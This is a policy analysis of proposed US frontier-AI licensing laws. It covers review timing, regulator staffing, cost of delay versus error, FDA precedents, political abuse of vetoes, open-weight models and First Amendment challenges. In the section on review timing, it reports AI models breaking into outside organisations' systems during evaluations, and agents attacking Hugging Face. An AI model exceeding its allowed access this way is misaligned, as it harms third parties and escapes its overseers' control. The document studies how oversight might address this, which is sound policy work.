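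Passing a bill may not be enough, since Trump's September comments suggest that he would veto new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at a minimum of 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

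### Is launch the right moment?

A review that starts when a model is ready for sale comes too late to prevent the model from breaking into outside organisations' systems during earlier tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations, and in September it disclosed a fourth break-in. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some of them were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released.

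The right time for a check depends on the danger. The risk that customers will misuse a model rises sharply at launch, when many more people can use it. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A model that acts against its instructions can do harm as soon as the developer connects it to tools and the internet, which often happens months before launch. The American AI Security Act is therefore best suited to misuse. On paper, the FRONTIER Act covers all three dangers better because the commerce secretary could restrict internal use. However, its audits are annual, and continuous assessment applies only to the largest developers.

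Compulsory testing could also make accidents more likely. In an NSA review, testers would run a dangerous model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off, as happened in the evaluations that went wrong. The law should therefore set containment rules for testers as well as developers.

Supporters of a launch review have good practical arguments, though. A launch is easy to identify, while a developer may train, adjust and use a model continuously for months. Developers also want to launch, so the government has more leverage then than at any later time. A permit before training would come too early for anyone to know what the model will be able to do, so officials would have to rely on the amount of computing and the developer's plans.

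Inspectors could instead check security before a developer first gives a new model tools and internet access, then review the model's capabilities before launch. The first check could be short because it concerns the computers and the monitoring rather than everything the model can do. Unlike a launch review alone, it would have directly addressed the evaluation breaches.

### Do governments have enough staff?

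The US testing body, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year and no permanent director. It also had no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That June draft, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

By a rough estimate, this would be enough for launch reviews. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each submitted four models or major updates a year, there would be 24 reviews. At 30 days each, about two would be under way at any time, or about four if every review took the full 60 days. Four teams of 20 specialists, at an assumed $400,000 per person including overheads, would cost $32 million a year. Computing and secure buildings would add to the cost, and the workload would rise quickly if many small updates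 counted as substantial modifications. Launches also come in clusters, as on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them.

Hiring inspectors could be harder than funding them. Developers pay well, and specialists in hacking may know little about biology. Gottheimer prefers the NSA to private testers because it has cyber expertise and security clearances, but the agency would need other agencies' help to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

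The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would rely on private verifiers instead. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator. Private verifiers may well hire faster, but they would recruit from the same few hundred specialists. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough of them.

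Nat Purser called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", though she wanted further changes, according to Capitol Releases. She works for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the kind of AI audits the bill would require.

#### What happens when the regulator is late

Under the American AI Security Act, an understaffed NSA could miss its deadlines and lose its power to delay launches. A government that disliked the law could produce the same result by not hiring anyone. If developers instead had to wait indefinitely, officials could block a model by doing nothing. Congress could avoid both problems by letting a judge grant one short extension when the agency showed specific evidence of danger.

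The history of drug approval suggests that more funding helps shorten the wait. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has agreed to review deadlines. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Jayapal's plan would similarly use charter fees to fund the new authority. An agency funded by industry may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay it, so Congress should set the fees in law and not let them depend on the outcome of a review.

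However, deadlines can lead to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before an FDA deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide (1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. But the finding is a reason to watch for rushed approvals near day 30 or day 60.

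### What do delay and error cost?

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. To compare these errors, let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious hidden danger, *e* the chance that the review finds and fixes it, *H* the harm the review would then prevent, and *D* the cost of the delay. The review is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *D*

Suppose a 30-day delay costs society $200 million, 1% of models have a serious hidden danger, and the review catches half of those. The review is then worth its cost only if the average harm exceeds $40 billion. If the harm were $1 billion, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the chance of finding and fixing a serious danger would have to be above 20%. People who expect AI accidents to resemble ordinary data breaches will therefore oppose a review that people who fear an engineered pandemic consider worthwhile. These invented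 figures can't settle that disagreement, but they show that it depends mainly on how likely and how large the worst harms are.

If a launch is delayed by a month, customers can keep using the old model, so society loses only the new model's extra benefit for that month. This loss is easy to exaggerate, but it could be substantial if the new model finds software flaws that defenders urgently need to fix. Giving defenders early access, as in OpenAI's staged launches, would reduce the loss without opening the model to everyone.

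Wrong refusals are likely to be common even with a fairly good test. If 2 of 24 submitted models were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would, on average, flag 1.6 dangerous models and 2.2 safe ones. More than half of the refusals would be mistakes. That error rate could be acceptable if refused developers got the reasons and a second review within two weeks, but much less so if a refusal kept a model off the market for a year.

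#### Evidence from drug approval

Critics of the FDA have long argued that it is too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the annual number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also happened in other countries. A drug that harms patients after approval causes a public scandal, but people who die while waiting for a good drug are rarely identified, so officials have a reason to delay.

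Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster drug approvals after 1992 saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is evidence that the earlier delays had been too long, but it doesn't mean that removing the review would have helped, because the faster system still required trials and approval.

The best level of caution also depends on what patients have to lose. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that trials for advanced pancreatic cancer should accept about a one-in-four chance of approving an ineffective drug, roughly ten times the usual limit, because patients have little time and few alternatives. The same reasoning points to stricter rules for AI models that might help cause a pandemic. Unlike patients who choose to take a risky drug, people harmed by someone else's use of a model never agreed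 to the risk.

#### Would an FDA for AI work?

In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended FDA-style oversight for advanced AI because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators could intervene at several points, from development to use after launch, and could demand more evidence as the risks grew.

Carpenter, who has written a major history of the FDA, is less confident. He and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. The regulated product is hard to define, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms, and the risks can spread from one system to another. Several companies may also contribute to one product, so it isn't always clear who should apply for approval. They did not rule out approval, but recommended learning first from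 other forms of regulation and from better tests.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues warned that regulators may lack both the technical methods and the institutions to carry out a licensing law, and that a rule meant to reduce one problem can worsen another.

These objections are strongest against a broad licence declaring that a model is "safe". A narrower review could assess whether a particular model, with particular safeguards, gives unskilled people substantial help with a biological or cyber attack. Testers can already study this, though imperfectly. The review would still miss unfamiliar dangers, so the government would need the power to act after launch, even on models it had approved.

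### Would approval help large firms or political allies?

Compulsory review would be hardest on small developers, which have less money to prepare for it or survive a delay. Established firms may therefore support licensing partly because it keeps competitors out.

The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by applying its most expensive duties to the largest developers. A company below the spending thresholds would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a licensed verifier. This exemption leaves a gap, however, because a small company might cheaply train a dangerous model by copying a larger model's answers. Lawmakers could instead use a short capability test to decide which models need a review, and pay for small developers' reviews with public funds. This would protect competition without exempting dangerous models.

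Political favour is harder to deal with. A federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That case concerned government contracts, but an official who could veto launches could punish a company in much the same way. Even if a court later overturned the veto, the company would already have lost months.

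The FRONTIER Act would protect against such abuse in several ways. The commerce secretary would have to explain the danger in writing, tell Congress within three days, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then no longer act as it did against Claude Fable 5 in June, unless it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

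But the secretary, a political appointee, could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. In most cases, no court could review it until a final order replaced it. Forty-five days is two and a half times as long as the Fable 5 suspension, and a company might lose most of a launch's commercial value in that time.

Anthropic's draft would put a judge in charge from the start. This need not be slow, because federal judges can grant a temporary order within hours, without hearing from the other side, if the harm is urgent enough. The draft's evidence requirement is a bigger obstacle. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of 2026's publicly known AI incidents caused damage close to the threshold. Officials might have strong evidence that a model could help make a weapon but none that anyone was about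 to use it that way, so a judge could decide that the risk was not yet imminent.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk more loosely, as a "present or impending" one, so the government could act on an existing risk even if the disaster was not close. That makes it easier to stop a dangerous model, but also to misuse the power. Letting the secretary act alone for a few days and then requiring a judge's approval would be a reasonable compromise.

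### Open-weight and foreign models

An approval requirement makes the most sense when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by treating the release of weights as a substantial modification, which would require a new public report but not anyone's approval.

The government would also need a different test for models with open weights. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptable without safeguards and after cheap fine-tuning. Many capable models would probably fail. Supporters of open models object that this would hurt researchers and small companies, who use the weights to study AI and to avoid depending on a few suppliers. A reviewer should count those benefits and compare the model with what people can already download, using a fixed baseline so that the standard doesn't shift over time.

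An American approval requirement would not stop a developer in China from publishing weights. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from federal devices, but private companies and criminals could still use them. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, warned against America regulating itself "into falling behind China", but she was criticising a patchwork of state laws, not federal review.

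Foreign competition limits what a refusal can achieve but doesn't make it pointless. China's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability in July. If a foreign model with the same cyber capability arrives six months later, keeping the American model restricted gives defenders six months to repair their systems. A 30-day review would use only a small part of a six-month lead. These benefits would shrink if the gap fell to a few weeks, and regulators would then need an agreement with China or much stronger defences.

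### Would licensing survive in court?

Congress can regulate products sold across state lines under its commerce power, so a federal launch review would have a firm legal basis. An agency that based a licensing system on an old, general law would be in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A statute such as the American AI Security Act could provide that permission. The statute would also have to give the agency an understandable principle to follow, a test the Court applied fairly generously in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme.

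#### Is a model speech?

The most serious challenge would come under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks. Developers could argue that software is speech and that a launch review is therefore censorship.

They have some support for the first part of that argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Model weights look more like that program, since people run them but can't read them for ideas. A model's answers are closer to ordinary speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide,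 at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

A requirement to test whether a model can break into computer networks would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a requirement to test whether its answers are harmful or politically biased. China's filing system, which tests how chatbots answer political questions, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

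#### Deadlines, reasons and a judge

Even if courts treated a model as speech, a licensing law might survive with enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it lacked them. The Court held that a licensing board must, within a short, fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court. In court, the board must prove its case, and the judge must rule promptly.

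Gottheimer's bill would be helped under this test by its fixed period and the right to launch if the government is late. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be more vulnerable because companies could not get ordinary court review for 45 days. A company could still go to court immediately to argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional, but the bill does not clearly allow an immediate challenge to how the secretary used that power in its case. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a launch.

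A classified threshold would also raise a problem of fair notice. The Constitution requires fair notice of what the law forbids, and a developer can't know it is breaking a limit it isn't allowed to see. Publishing the standard would reduce this problem, and a lawyer with a security clearance could examine the secret test questions for the developer.

Courts would find it hardest to decide a case about publishing a model's weights. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because the possible harm was so grave. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A judge might accept the same argument about a model that could help make a biological weapon, but the government would need strong evidence about that model. Its case would also weaken once people could download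 an equally capable model from abroad.
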